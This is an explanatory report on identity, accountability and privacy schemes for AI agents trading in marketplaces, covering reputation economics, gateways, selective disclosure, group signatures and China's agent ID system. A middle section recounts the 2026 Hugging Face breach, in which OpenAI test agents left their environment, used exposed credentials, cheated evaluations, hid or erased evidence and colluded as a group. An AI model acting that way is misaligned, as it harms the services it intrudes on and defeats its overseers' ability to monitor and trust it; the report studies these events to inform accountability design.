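Flanagan gives several reasons for wanting information about an agent. If an agent overspends on a trip or leaks a confidential document, someone has to work out who is liable, which requires knowing who took part, what authority each party had and what each one did. A service that wants to offer agents a more efficient way to place orders needs to know only that the visitor is an agent. Services also need to keep out malicious requests, and a business that earns money from advertisements may want to know when a visitor won't look at any. She concludes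 that these purposes call for very different information, and that some may not require identifying the agent at all.

### Seven tasks and the least each one needs

The table divides accountability into seven tasks and estimates the least information that would do each job.

| Task | Least information | Who must see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an act | A unique ID, with a sealed link to the deployer or principal | The counterpart's software stores the ID; an investigator sees the name | ID during the deal; name only after a complaint |
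| Checking authority | A signed permission with its scope, limits and expiry date | The system that accepts the order | Before each order |
| Stopping an agent | Whether someone has revoked the ID; a way to contact the operator | Services that deal with the agent; anyone it is harming | Status at each request; contact when something goes wrong |
| Building a reputation | A persistent pseudonym with a record of past orders | Counterparts in the same market | Before a deal |
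| Limiting duplicate identities | Proof that the principal has no other account there | The marketplace | At registration |
| Recalling a faulty model | The exact version behind each ID | Deployers and incident responders | After someone finds the fault |
| Telling people they face an AI | AI status | The person | At the start of the conversation |

Tracing an agent can work like tracing a car by its number plate, a comparison that Chan and colleagues use in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Anyone can read the plate, but the owner's name is in a register. When the hinges arrive late, the furniture maker gives the seller's ID to whoever keeps the register and learns that Harrow ran the agent for the hinge maker. The ID may have to lead to several parties. Chan and colleagues note that an employee, the managers who review the agent's work and their company could all share responsibility. An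 insurer might also have agreed to cover some of the loss.

The link also has to outlast the agent. Some of the agents in Arbel's story of the slow internet connection had been gone for months when the FBI arrived. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay available, but they note that financial institutions already have to keep records for set periods. They also warn of *instance spoofing*, in which an attacker attaches someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. An investigator would then follow the link to an innocent company, which could be worse than finding nothing. To prevent this, the agent's software would have to sign each message with a key that belongs to the ID.

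A service can check that an agent has permission without identifying who gave it. Flanagan explains that identifying the software that sent a request does little to show whether the service should allow it. If the furniture maker pays in advance, the hinge manufacturer's ordering system can run the checks that Loosemore describes without identifying the company that placed the order. If the furniture maker buys on credit, the manufacturer needs someone to pursue for the money, but the sealed link can supply the name if a payment fails.

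When a rule about who may use an agent depends on an attribute left out of the agent's ID, the rule can fail or shut out everyone unless someone has arranged a way to check that attribute. Biometric Update describes a US government directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. This doesn't justify putting nationality in every agent's ID, where it would be a far more dangerous tag than the model family.

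To recall a faulty agent, responders need to know its exact version, because the model family is too broad. If release 4.2 of a purchasing agent has a fault, a search for every agent built on Qwen would also find thousands that work properly. But nobody can recall a model's weights after its provider has released them, so for an agent that the furniture maker runs on its own computers, responders could only tell the furniture maker to update it and tell services to stop accepting the old version.

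None of the seven rows requires showing the bargaining model its counterpart's model family or provider. Ordinary software can check a permission, a revocation list or a proof of uniqueness, then let the negotiation go ahead or end it.

Arbel and colleagues would object that the table is mostly about finding people and companies. They expect agents to work for longer with less supervision and to make decisions that no human reviews, so they think penalizing the owner won't always prevent harm. The law would then have to act on the agents directly, for example by confiscating their funds, and penalizing the wrong agent would not deter anyone.

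Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise its acts only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues predict that the AI systems in charge of its money would share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each corporation would come to act as a single unit. That prediction is speculative, and the plan would need new law. Even under this scheme, a counterpart would check a certificate that names the corporation but needn't name the model.

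### The cost of names that anyone can replace

The rows on reputation and duplicate identities depend on each other, because a bad record means little to someone who can get a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this harms everyone else. They had in mind early internet sites such as eBay, where a banned user could return within minutes under another email address.

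In the model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either deals honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the honest player gets −1. If both cheat, both get 0. In every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name.

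When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps players honest. Each player deals honestly with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 in that round but suffers in the next, when the others don't deal honestly with them. Newcomers get fair treatment from the start.

When anyone can take a new name, a cheat can gain 1 unit of payoff by cheating today and return tomorrow as a newcomer. If others treat newcomers well, cheating carries no penalty. To deter it, they have to treat all newcomers badly, because they can't tell honest ones from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". In their version, established players cheat newcomers with probability q.

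How large does q have to be? Suppose an established player is thinking of cheating and then changing its name.

1. It gains 1 now, because it gets 2 instead of 1.
2. In the next round it is a newcomer. With probability 1 − α it meets an established player, who cheats it with probability q. It then gets −1 instead of 1. The expected loss is 2q(1 − α).
3. It also gives up the chance to cheat newcomers itself. With probability α it would have met one and gained an extra q on average, so it loses a further αq.
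4. The two losses add up to q(2 − α). The player suffers them only if it is still in the market, which has probability 1 − α.

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and q must be at least 0.58. Established players then have to cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings just to keep each other honest. Each such meeting destroys value, because the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. The average payoff falls from 1 to

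1 − α/(2 − α),

which is a loss of about 5%. If players stay for only four rounds, the loss is about 14%. These figures are for a large market in which mistakes are rare.

Punishing newcomers only after someone has cheated would not spare them in a large market. Somebody does something wrong in almost every round, by accident or out of malice, so the punishment would never stop. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues under these conditions.

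In real markets, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay sellers sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first. A hinge seller could ask every new buyer for a 30% deposit. That would burden honest first-time buyers, and a buyer whose agent got a new ID with each order would owe the deposit every time.

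The alternative of charging an entry fee for each new name works badly when some players are much richer than others. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and everyone stays for ten rounds on average. To stop rich players from cheating and then buying a new name, the fee would have to be at least 111. A poor player earns only 10 during its whole stay, so it would never join. In the hinge market, a fee that a large software firm would notice could keep out every small manufacturer.

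Friedman and Resnick prefer a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each person only one for each setting, such as an auction site. Other players can't link these names to each other or to the person, as with the pseudonyms from a personhood credential. People may still use ordinary, replaceable names, but others will distrust them. A newcomer with a once-in-a-lifetime identifier deserves trust from the first deal, since cheating would ruin the only trusted name they can have there. In the model, this restores full honesty, apart from accidents, without excluding anyone for lack of money.

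Moore (2018) distinguishes a name's *durability*, how hard it is to replace, from its *connectedness*, how far it links what a person does in different settings. A durable name that connects nothing can support limited accountability within one setting. Names that are easy to get cause harm mostly because they are also easy to replace, so a marketplace can prevent most of that harm by making names durable, without linking the furniture maker's hinge orders to anything else it does.

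Friedman and Resnick ask how broad a setting should be, such as whether one name should cover only eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (a collectable toy), all auctions on eBay, or all auctions on the internet. In a broader setting, a player has more to lose by cheating because their record is longer, but that record also reveals more about them. If the furniture maker's name covered only hinges, the furniture maker would have to start again as a newcomer to buy screws.

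For agents, the name has to belong to the principal, and all the principal's agents on that marketplace have to share it and its record. A person can't copy themselves, but the furniture maker can start a thousand purchasing agents in a minute, so giving each agent one name wouldn't limit how many names the company could get. A company could still get several names by setting up subsidiaries, much as Friedman and Resnick accept that a person might borrow other people's identities.

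Their players also calculate what a counterpart stands to lose, which a language model might not do. Chen's agents gave newcomers very little, so a first-time buyer whose name can't be replaced might still get poor terms.

### The Hugging Face breach

Marketplaces can set these conditions for agents that register. The agents that broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026 had not registered with anyone. They were taking part in an internal OpenAI test. The dates show how long it took to connect them with OpenAI:

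- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said that it had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous agents but states that the company didn't know which model they ran on.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about one of its own evaluations. Nobody yet saw a connection.
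- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.
- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

This account of the events of 17 to 20 July comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Agent IDs played no part in those events. Investigators made the connection because two companies compared evidence, and the public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, and says the case will probably raise questions about liability and disclosure.

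If each request had carried a signed ID, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. That would have saved several days, which might have mattered because OpenAI was still running the evaluation when its own alert came on 19 July. An ID wouldn't have prevented the break-in, and Hugging Face contained it without knowing whose agents were responsible.

But these agents would probably have carried no ID. A deployer's software normally adds the ID when a request leaves by an approved route, so an agent that leaves its permitted environment by another route bypasses that software. OpenAI says the test environment gave its models no direct internet access, so nobody had much reason to prepare IDs for outside services.

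An agent may have a reason to avoid identification. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents that cheated on a test worked hard to make the cheating look legitimate or to erase the evidence.

An intruding agent may even present someone else's identity. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents relied on exposed service credentials for much of this attack. A service that checked only whether a credential was genuine would have let the agents in and recorded the wrong name. A permission that also states who may use it and for what purpose offers more protection, since an agent that steals it would have to stay within those limits.

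The recall row has better support. By 23 July, teams at OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved. On 29 July, OpenAI found another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down too. A complete inventory of versions might have avoided the six-day delay, but it was OpenAI that needed it. Showing the version to Hugging Face or anyone else would have made no difference.

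The agents also developed identities without any ID scheme. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* summarises an independent review by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents gave themselves names, which they used to sign messages and address each other. When PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main message board, was running out of budget, it wrote up its progress and handed it to another agent with the same task and more budget left. This successor used the name PHASEONE[big].

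Many agents came to put the group's goals above their own. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR and Redwood relied partly on AI tools to read the messages behind these findings, and they rated the tools' judgement well below that of human researchers.

This group wasn't limited to one model family. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in a marketplace that hides model family might therefore still form groups around a common task or shared channel. The episode provides little evidence about unequal bargains because these agents had the same goal and no reason to bargain with each other. The names they chose were also useless for accountability, since any other agent could use them and no register connected them to OpenAI.

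The day after OpenAI published its technical report, it issued an open letter on cyber defence with more than 100 other organisations. One of the letter's requests, according to SC Media UK, is that AI companies make sure that "agentic identities are traceable and accountable". A sealed link would satisfy that request as well as a public label.

### Should a counterpart see the model family?

Some people would still want the counterpart to see more than the table allows. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues point out that a person or company may know that they are dealing with an AI but not that this system is unusually easy to attack. If they knew, they could check its actions more carefully or refuse to deal with it. Agents on the same release often share flaws, so the model's name can serve as a warning.

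But the model's name is only a rough indicator of risk. Suppose 100 purchasing agents run on Qwen. Seventy have a security patch, and 2% of their orders are void because someone has hijacked the agent. The other 30 lack the patch, and 20% of their orders are void. If a void order costs the hinge seller $2,000, a seller that sees only "Qwen" should add $148 to every order to cover the group's average rate of 7.4%. If the seller can check for a certificate of the patch, it should instead add $40 for agents that have one and $400 for those that don't. Deployers that install the patch then no longer pay for the risk from those that haven't, which gives the rest a reason to install it.

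The risk also depends on how a deployer sets the model up. Biometric Update draws this lesson from the incidents of 2026, in which the agents' credentials, tools and network access mattered as well as the model. It also cites a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to rate a model as a company will deploy it and to repeat the rating after updates. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product, although this figure comes from the company whose models caused the problem. A counterpart that knew only the model's name would have missed this difference in risk.

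Certificates also have weaknesses. Somebody has to run the tests and pay for them, and as the TRUSTe case showed, a badly run scheme can attract the firms that buyers should avoid. If every GPT agent has the certificate and few small deployers on Qwen can afford it, certification becomes a proxy for using GPT. Certificates also don't cover newly discovered flaws.

The best argument for disclosing an agent's model is that sellers can respond faster when a new flaw is discovered. A seller that knows which version each agent uses can pause orders from the affected ones at once, while a seller that relies on certificates has to wait for the certifier to withdraw them. The seller needs the exact version for this, not the model family. Its ordering software can check the version against a public list of faults, so the model that negotiates the price doesn't need to be given the version or the family.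 If certifiers can withdraw certificates within hours, most of this advantage disappears.

Ramil and colleagues would tie an ID to the model for a different reason. An operator can secretly replace the model that earned a good track record. Under their scheme, the ID would therefore include a fingerprint of the model and a record of how it normally performs. If someone swapped the model, its behaviour would stop matching that record. The ID would also include a time-limited delegation from a human, so that the owner couldn't deny responsibility.

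Anyone can compute the fingerprint of an open-weight model such as Qwen, so a visible fingerprint reveals the model family to every counterpart that looks it up. A seller that wants to know whether an agent's old record still applies would only need a notice such as "The model behind this name changed on 3 March." The registrar could keep the fingerprint private.

Even this notice could cause trouble, because a security patch may change the fingerprint too. If sellers trusted an agent's record less after every change, deployers would delay installing patches. Someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to report.

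Capability raises a harder problem. Chan and colleagues suggested that a user might want to avoid agents stronger than their own. But a strong agent could use the same information to identify counterparts that bargain badly and save its worst offers for them. Certifying an agent's bargaining ability would be as dangerous as disclosing the model's name, and perhaps more so because the certificate would be more accurate.

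Compatibility is the weakest reason to name an agent's model. Two agents need to share a message format and protocol version, and A2A cards already list both without naming a model.

The remaining attribute is the provider's name. A buyer may reasonably prefer a firm it knows, just as it may prefer a known brand of steel. But requiring every agent to name its provider would give large firms an advantage in every negotiation, whether or not their agents behave better. Making disclosure optional protects small providers only partly. Providers with a good reputation will usually disclose their names anyway, and buyers will then suspect those that don't, as they would suspect agents without a personhood credential.

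### What an agent's ID reveals about its user

Even if an ID names neither the model nor the provider, it may reveal a lot about the person using the agent. Flanagan reports that standards writers at the San Francisco meeting discussed whether existing login systems identify a piece of software or one running instance of it. The difference affects privacy because everyone who uses the software shares its label, while an instance's ID may cover only what one person did in an afternoon. If that instance creates sub-agents with linked IDs, the IDs connect everything the sub-agents do for that person.

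An agent's activity can also reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Flanagan compares an observer who knows that a person visited several airline websites with one who knows that the person asked an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs the route, the date and perhaps the medical requirement. No single party needs the whole instruction, but anyone who can link the agent's dealings with the airline, the calendar and the prospective employer might be able to reconstruct it.

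She worries most about identifiers that let separate services do this. An agent doesn't reveal its user by declaring itself an agent, but the information it provides to gain trust might. People use agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness, or use websites that a disability makes difficult. The more proof services demand before dealing with an agent, the more information they collect about these people.

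Some of the rows in the table make this worse. Tracing requires someone to keep logs long after the deal, and the log that shows why the agent promised a delivery date may also contain the user's reasons for needing it. Sealing the user's name doesn't help if the rest of the log identifies them. It is therefore safer for each service to keep only its own part of the record and for an investigator to combine the parts when a complaint justifies it. This slows investigations, particularly when an agent has worked with a dozen others.

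Using a separate name for each setting, as Friedman and Resnick propose, limits what services can connect only if nothing else in the deal identifies the user. In the hinge deal, the furniture maker has to give a delivery address to receive the 20,000 hinges, so the seller will learn who the buyer is even if the ID leaves that out. But to agree on a price, the seller needs at most a rough location to work out the cost of transport. The marketplace could hold back the full address until both agents have accepted the deal.

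## Can an agent be accountable without showing its counterpart a tag?

A marketplace that withholds a delivery address until both agents agree on a price can also withhold the buyer's model family and provider, but it still needs a way to find the furniture maker if something goes wrong. Several designs provide both privacy and accountability, to different degrees. In the simplest, a trusted company reads everything and passes on very little. The strongest use cryptography to let an agent prove it is allowed to trade without revealing who it is.

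### A gateway between the agents

After finding that agents split into factions along visible tags, Del Giudice and colleagues recommended that agents see only descriptions of each other's capabilities that matter for the task. An *orchestrator*, the software that directs the agents, would keep the provider's identity for routing, debugging and accountability. Between companies, a *gateway* that every message has to pass through could do the same job. In the hinge market it would work like this:

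1. The purchasing agent sends the gateway its offer, its full ID and its permission from the furniture maker.
2. The gateway checks that the signature is genuine, that the permission covers the offer, and that nobody has revoked the ID or reported a fault in this version.
3. It stores all of this in a log.
4. It tells the seller's model only that a buyer with 40 completed orders offers $1.18 each for 20,000 hinges, with delivery by 1 March.

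A2A does nearly the opposite, since a counterpart that logs in can get a more detailed card than a stranger.

The runs without tags in Del Giudice's experiments were a small version of this design, since only the experimenters knew each agent's family. But the experimenters had no stake in the result, whereas a marketplace might have one because it sells hinges of its own.

An agent can also reveal a tag in conversation. The seller's agent can ask which model the buyer's agent runs on, and the buyer's agent may answer. The answer may well be wrong, since the models in those experiments usually misidentified their own family, but false tags divided agents too. The gateway would have to block such questions, or the deployer would have to tell its agent not to answer them.

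### What changes when a system hides who wrote what

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured the effect of removing a different label. They studied *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. In the main experiment, five copies of one model debated, and each saw its own previous answer and that of one other copy. The usual prompt labelled each answer as the agent's own or a peer's, and the anonymised prompt removed those labels.

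When the two answers differed, the agent could switch to its peer's answer, keep its own or give a new one. Let Δ be the share of cases in which it switched minus the share in which it kept its own. Choi and colleagues model this gap as

Δ = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T.

Here b_peer and b_own are the agent's existing belief in each answer, w_peer and w_own are the extra weight it gives each answer because of its source, and T is the total of its beliefs after the update. Without marks, the agent can't weight the answers by source, so w_peer = w_own. The difference between b_peer and b_own should average to zero because all the agents are copies of one model. Anonymisation should therefore bring the average Δ close to zero.

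The table gives the results for one of the four sets of questions, on professional medicine.

| Model | Δ with marks | Δ without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |

With marks, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, the average size of the gap between these two rates fell from 0.23 to 0.07. The gap shrank in 16 combinations and grew in four, three of which had almost no gap with marks. The fourth was Llama-8B on medicine, which favoured its peers' answers with marks and favoured its own about as strongly without them. It may have preferred its own wording.

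On the medical questions, anonymity also made Qwen-32B abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often. But the model adopted a peer's correct answer 14.9% less often.

These agents were working together, so the results don't show how a seller's agent would set a price. The marks also only distinguished "self" from "peer", not one model family from another. Still, the study shows that a few words of attribution can account for much of how a model treats an answer, and that deleting those words usually counters this effect without retraining the model.

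### Proving one attribute at a time

A gateway's operator sees everything. With selective disclosure, an agent can instead prove an attribute directly to its counterpart. A common format called SD-JWT works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a security certifier, lists the agent's attributes. For each attribute it computes a fingerprint h = H(r, name, value), where r is a fresh random number and H is a function that nobody can run backwards.
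2. The issuer signs the list of fingerprints. It gives the agent the signed list, the attributes and the random numbers.
3. To prove that it has a security patch, the agent sends the signed list, together with the name, value and random number for that attribute alone.
4. The counterpart recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list.

Without the random numbers, the counterpart could compute the fingerprints of "model: Qwen" and "model: GPT" and see which one was on the list.

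The signed list looks the same every time, so two sellers who compare records can tell they dealt with the same agent. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the agent proves that it holds a valid signature without showing it. *AI Identity* describes zero-knowledge proofs for agents as an emerging tool and reports that one vendor, Indicio, already issues credentials directly to agents. Another vendor offers agent wallets with selective disclosure, according to SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes combining these techniques with existing identity standards and regulations as a significant challenge.

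Selective disclosure has another weakness in negotiations, because the seller's agent can ask the buyer's agent to prove that it runs on GPT and charge more if it refuses. A gateway handles this better, since the marketplace decides which questions anyone may ask.

### A different name in each setting

Hiding an agent's attributes achieves little if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere. Ramil and colleagues define an agent's full identity as everything known about it across all the domains where it operates. Anyone who sees the same identifier in two domains can start to piece that identity together.

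The furniture maker's software can use the same method as personhood credentials to turn one secret key into a pseudonym for all its agents in the hinge market and a different pseudonym for the screw market.

SpruceID offers *pairwise identifiers*, which give an agent a separate name for each relationship. These protect privacy better than a single name does, but they can split up the agent's record. If the purchasing agent uses a different name with every hinge seller, no seller can find out that it paid the others on time. To build a reputation, the agent has to use the same name across the whole marketplace.

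### Signatures that an authority can open

A *group signature* shows that some member of a group signed a message but hides which one. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out the standard parts, which would fit the hinge market like this:

1. An *issuer* checks the hinge maker and admits its sales agent to the group. The agent receives a secret signing key.
2. The agent signs its offers. The furniture maker checks each signature with one public key that serves the whole group.
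3. If the hinges arrive late, the furniture maker sends the signed offer to an *opener*, the only party that can find out which member signed it.
4. The opener names the signer and supplies a proof. Others can check the proof, so the opener can't blame an innocent member.

The design also guarantees that the opener can trace every valid signature a member produces. With a *ring signature*, however, the signer picks the other members of the group, and nobody can ever find out who signed. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes this anonymity as essential for whistle-blowers, but it would prevent the furniture maker from finding out whom to sue.

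If each provider runs a group for its own agents, a valid signature reveals the provider and so acts as a tag. To avoid this, the group has to include every agent that the marketplace admits.

Two group signatures by the same agent also look unrelated, so the agent can't build up a record. In *linkable* versions, counterparts can see that the same member made both. But once the opener names the signer of one signature, everyone who holds that member's other signatures knows who made them too.

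### Credentials that limit how often an agent acts

Suppose the marketplace allows each company 100 offers a day, so that no buyer can flood sellers with absurdly low ones. It could count offers under each pseudonym, but then it could follow each company's activity all day. An anonymous credential with a built-in limit avoids this:

1. The furniture maker registers once and receives a credential for its secret key sk.
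2. For its i-th offer on day d, its agent computes a serial number s = F(sk, d, i), where F is the one-way function that also produces a personhood credential's pseudonyms.
3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that s comes from a registered key and that i lies between 1 and 100.
4. The marketplace refuses any serial number that it has already seen that day.

The furniture maker has only 100 valid serial numbers a day, so a 101st offer would have to repeat one. The marketplace learns that each offer is within some company's limit but can't tell which offers came from the same company.

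In the basic version, nobody can lift the anonymity. Some versions expose a holder who uses the same serial number twice, but this catches only excessive use. If the hinges are late, the furniture maker needs another way to find the seller, so this credential can supplement the other designs but not replace them.

| Design | What the counterpart learns | Who can name the company | Use with agents |
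|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The offer and whatever facts the gateway passes on | The gateway's operator | Researchers recommend it after laboratory tests |
| Selective disclosure | The attributes shown, and who issued the credential | The issuer, if it keeps records | Vendors offer it |
| Name for each setting | The record under that name | Whoever registered the key, if they keep the company's name | Vendors offer pairwise versions |
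| Group signature | That some member signed | The opener | Established for corporate communication and for checking remote devices |
| Credential with a limit | That the agent is within its limit | Nobody, in the basic version | Porcelli proposes a related token scheme for people's software, but current wallets can't enforce its limit |

### One hinge order, from admission to tracing

China's national identity layer for agents comes closest to a complete design. The team that built it describes it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and report only internal testing, so the paper doesn't show how well the system works in practice.

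The system relies on *split-knowledge binding*, in which one organisation knows who the principal is, another knows which agents belong to that principal, and neither knows both. Suppose a Chinese marketplace combines this with a gateway and handles payment and delivery itself, so that no invoice reveals the hinge maker's name. The system assumes that agents run on their principal's own computers, so the hinge maker runs Harrow's software on its own server.

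To get its sales agent admitted to the marketplace, the hinge maker first proves its identity to the national register of organisations. (Individuals would use a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.) The State Information Center (SIC), a government institution, receives a reference number and confirmation that the company is real, but not the company's name. The SIC records the agent's public key beside the reference number and gives the agent a credential that shows only that it acts for a verified principal. The marketplace's gateway checks this credential and presents the agent to buyers as "Seller 418".

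During negotiation, the agent generates a fresh proof from its credential for every call that matters. If the SIC revokes the credential, the next call fails. The gateway keeps the proofs and passes on only offers and records of completed orders.

The marketplace also needs a log that neither side can quietly rewrite. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, supplies a method. Let e_t be the content of entry t, h_(t−1) the fingerprint of the entry before it, and K the agent's private key. The agent's software then signs

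σ_t = Sign(K, e_t + h_(t−1)),

where the plus sign means that one follows the other. If the hinge maker later changes the entry that promised delivery by 1 March, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. *InterSAGE* keeps K in a protected part of the software that the language model can't reach. An attacker who hijacks the model can't rewrite its past promises but can still make it sign new ones. The hinge maker could also delete the last few entries without breaking the chain, so the gateway and the buyer should keep copies.

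**Dispute.** The hinges arrive three weeks late, and the hinge maker denies authorising the date. The furniture maker sends the marketplace the signed promise. The marketplace checks the signature, the chain and the permission the hinge maker gave its agent. If the permission covered delivery dates, the denial fails. If it didn't, the gateway should have stopped the offer, and the marketplace may share the blame. If Seller 418 paid a deposit when it joined and the deposit covers the loss, the dispute can end without anyone learning the hinge maker's name.

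**Tracing.** If the deposit is too small, the furniture maker has to go to a court or another legal authority, because it can't find out the name itself. The authority orders the SIC to hand over the reference number for Seller 418's agent, then orders the register to disclose which company the number belongs to. Only the authority sees both answers. The hinge maker can in turn bring a claim against Harrow if the software was at fault.

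The trace can still lead to the wrong party. The paper predicts a market in *straw principals*, people paid, forced or tricked into registering agents for others. Because the system verifies a person only once, a single straw principal can register any number of agents. Sub-agents also share their parent's key, so an investigator can't tell which of them made the promise.

Without the gateway, the system would hide the company but not every tag. Each agent has one public address for all services, in the form agent-name@registry-suffix. The name might include "qwen", and the suffix could show foreign counterparts that the agent is registered in China. Services can also use the address to pool what they know about the agent. If the agent sells one factory's hinges every day, they may work out which factory it belongs to.

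### When harmless attributes add up

If a gateway lets through a few general attributes, their combination can come close to identifying an agent. If 10,000 agents are spread evenly over 5 providers, 4 versions and 10 jurisdictions, there are 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 combinations, with 50 agents in each. If the gateway also shows which of 25 trades an agent works in, and the agents are spread evenly over those too, only two agents share each combination.

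Real markets are less evenly divided, which makes agents in small groups easier to identify. Suppose a provider runs 2% of 10,000 agents, 5% of its agents use an old version, and a tenth of those are in Portugal. Then 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, so these three ordinary attributes identify a single agent.

Even a group of 50 protects an agent only from being singled out, because a seller can still charge all 50 more. The attributes the gateway shows can also reveal ones it hides. If nine in ten of a provider's agents run on Qwen, a seller who sees the provider can guess the model family and usually be right.

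Before passing on a combination of attributes, the gateway could check how many agents share it and whether those agents run on different models. The check would have to include everything the agent has already revealed under the same pseudonym, because a seller that learned the agent's jurisdiction in May and its version in June can combine them.

### Can a model recognise another by its writing?

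An agent's writing may reveal which model it runs on. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise copies of themselves. A model acting as judge questioned an unknown partner, which was equally likely to be a copy of the judge or a different model told to imitate the judge, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main experiment had 2,160 trials with nine models.

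| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% |
| Ministral 8B | 51% |
| Mistral Large | 45% |

Only some models were good at this, and they needed several turns of conversation. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Opus was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more, and most negotiations last at least three turns.

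A model can disguise itself as another, but this takes preparation. When Gemini was allowed to question a real copy of Opus beforehand, Opus could hardly tell the two apart. When Mitropolsky and colleagues banned questions about style and identity, most of the results they rechecked stayed the same, although Opus was among the judges the ban affected most. So judges don't rely on style alone, and a gateway that only smoothed out an agent's wording might not hide which model the agent runs on.

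These figures could overstate or understate the risk in a market. A purchasing agent has no reason to imitate the seller's model, so it may be easier to recognise than the imitators were. But the judges had been told to look for impostors and could ask anything, while a seller's agent is occupied with selling hinges. Also, knowing that a counterpart is a different model doesn't reveal which model it is.

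Agents also might not act on identity clues they could recognise. Del Giudice's agents did not form factions based on the faint traces of model family in each other's messages, though more capable models might make more use of such clues.

Style can also distinguish AI systems from people. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models favour text generated by language models. If this also happens in bargaining, a human sales representative who writes her own emails could get worse terms from a buyer's agent, even if the gateway never reveals that she is human.

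The gateway could remove most of the style by turning every message into a form with fields for price, quantity, delivery date and penalty. This would also block many hidden instructions. But the seller's agent could no longer explain that delivery in April would be cheaper because the factory is busy in March, and both companies might miss a better deal. A form also wouldn't hide habits such as always lowering the price by 2%.

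### The power to lift anonymity

Anyone who can identify the company behind an agent can misuse that ability. An ordinary gateway is the most exposed, because one company holds every name, price and spending limit. Its staff could sell the data, and a single break-in could reveal all of it.

Splitting the knowledge reduces this risk, because a thief would need both the SIC's records of agents and the identity service's records of names to link the two. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that the protection fails if the state compels both organisations. The software would carry out an improper request, so only law and procedure could stop it. The system does not notify the person or company traced. Officials who first use traces to investigate serious fraud could later use them for minor offences or routine surveillance.

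Even without names, the SIC can link all of one principal's agents into a single profile and cut them all off by revoking their credentials. Its rules allow this only at the request of authorised government agencies. The paper doesn't settle which agencies qualify or how a principal could appeal.

A *threshold* scheme would offer stronger protection. For example, five organisations could each hold part of a key, and any three together could open a signature. Two corrupt organisations could not open one on their own, and a lawful trace would still work if two were unavailable. The paper accepts that this resists abuse better than its own design, but argues that a national version would be hard to run and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

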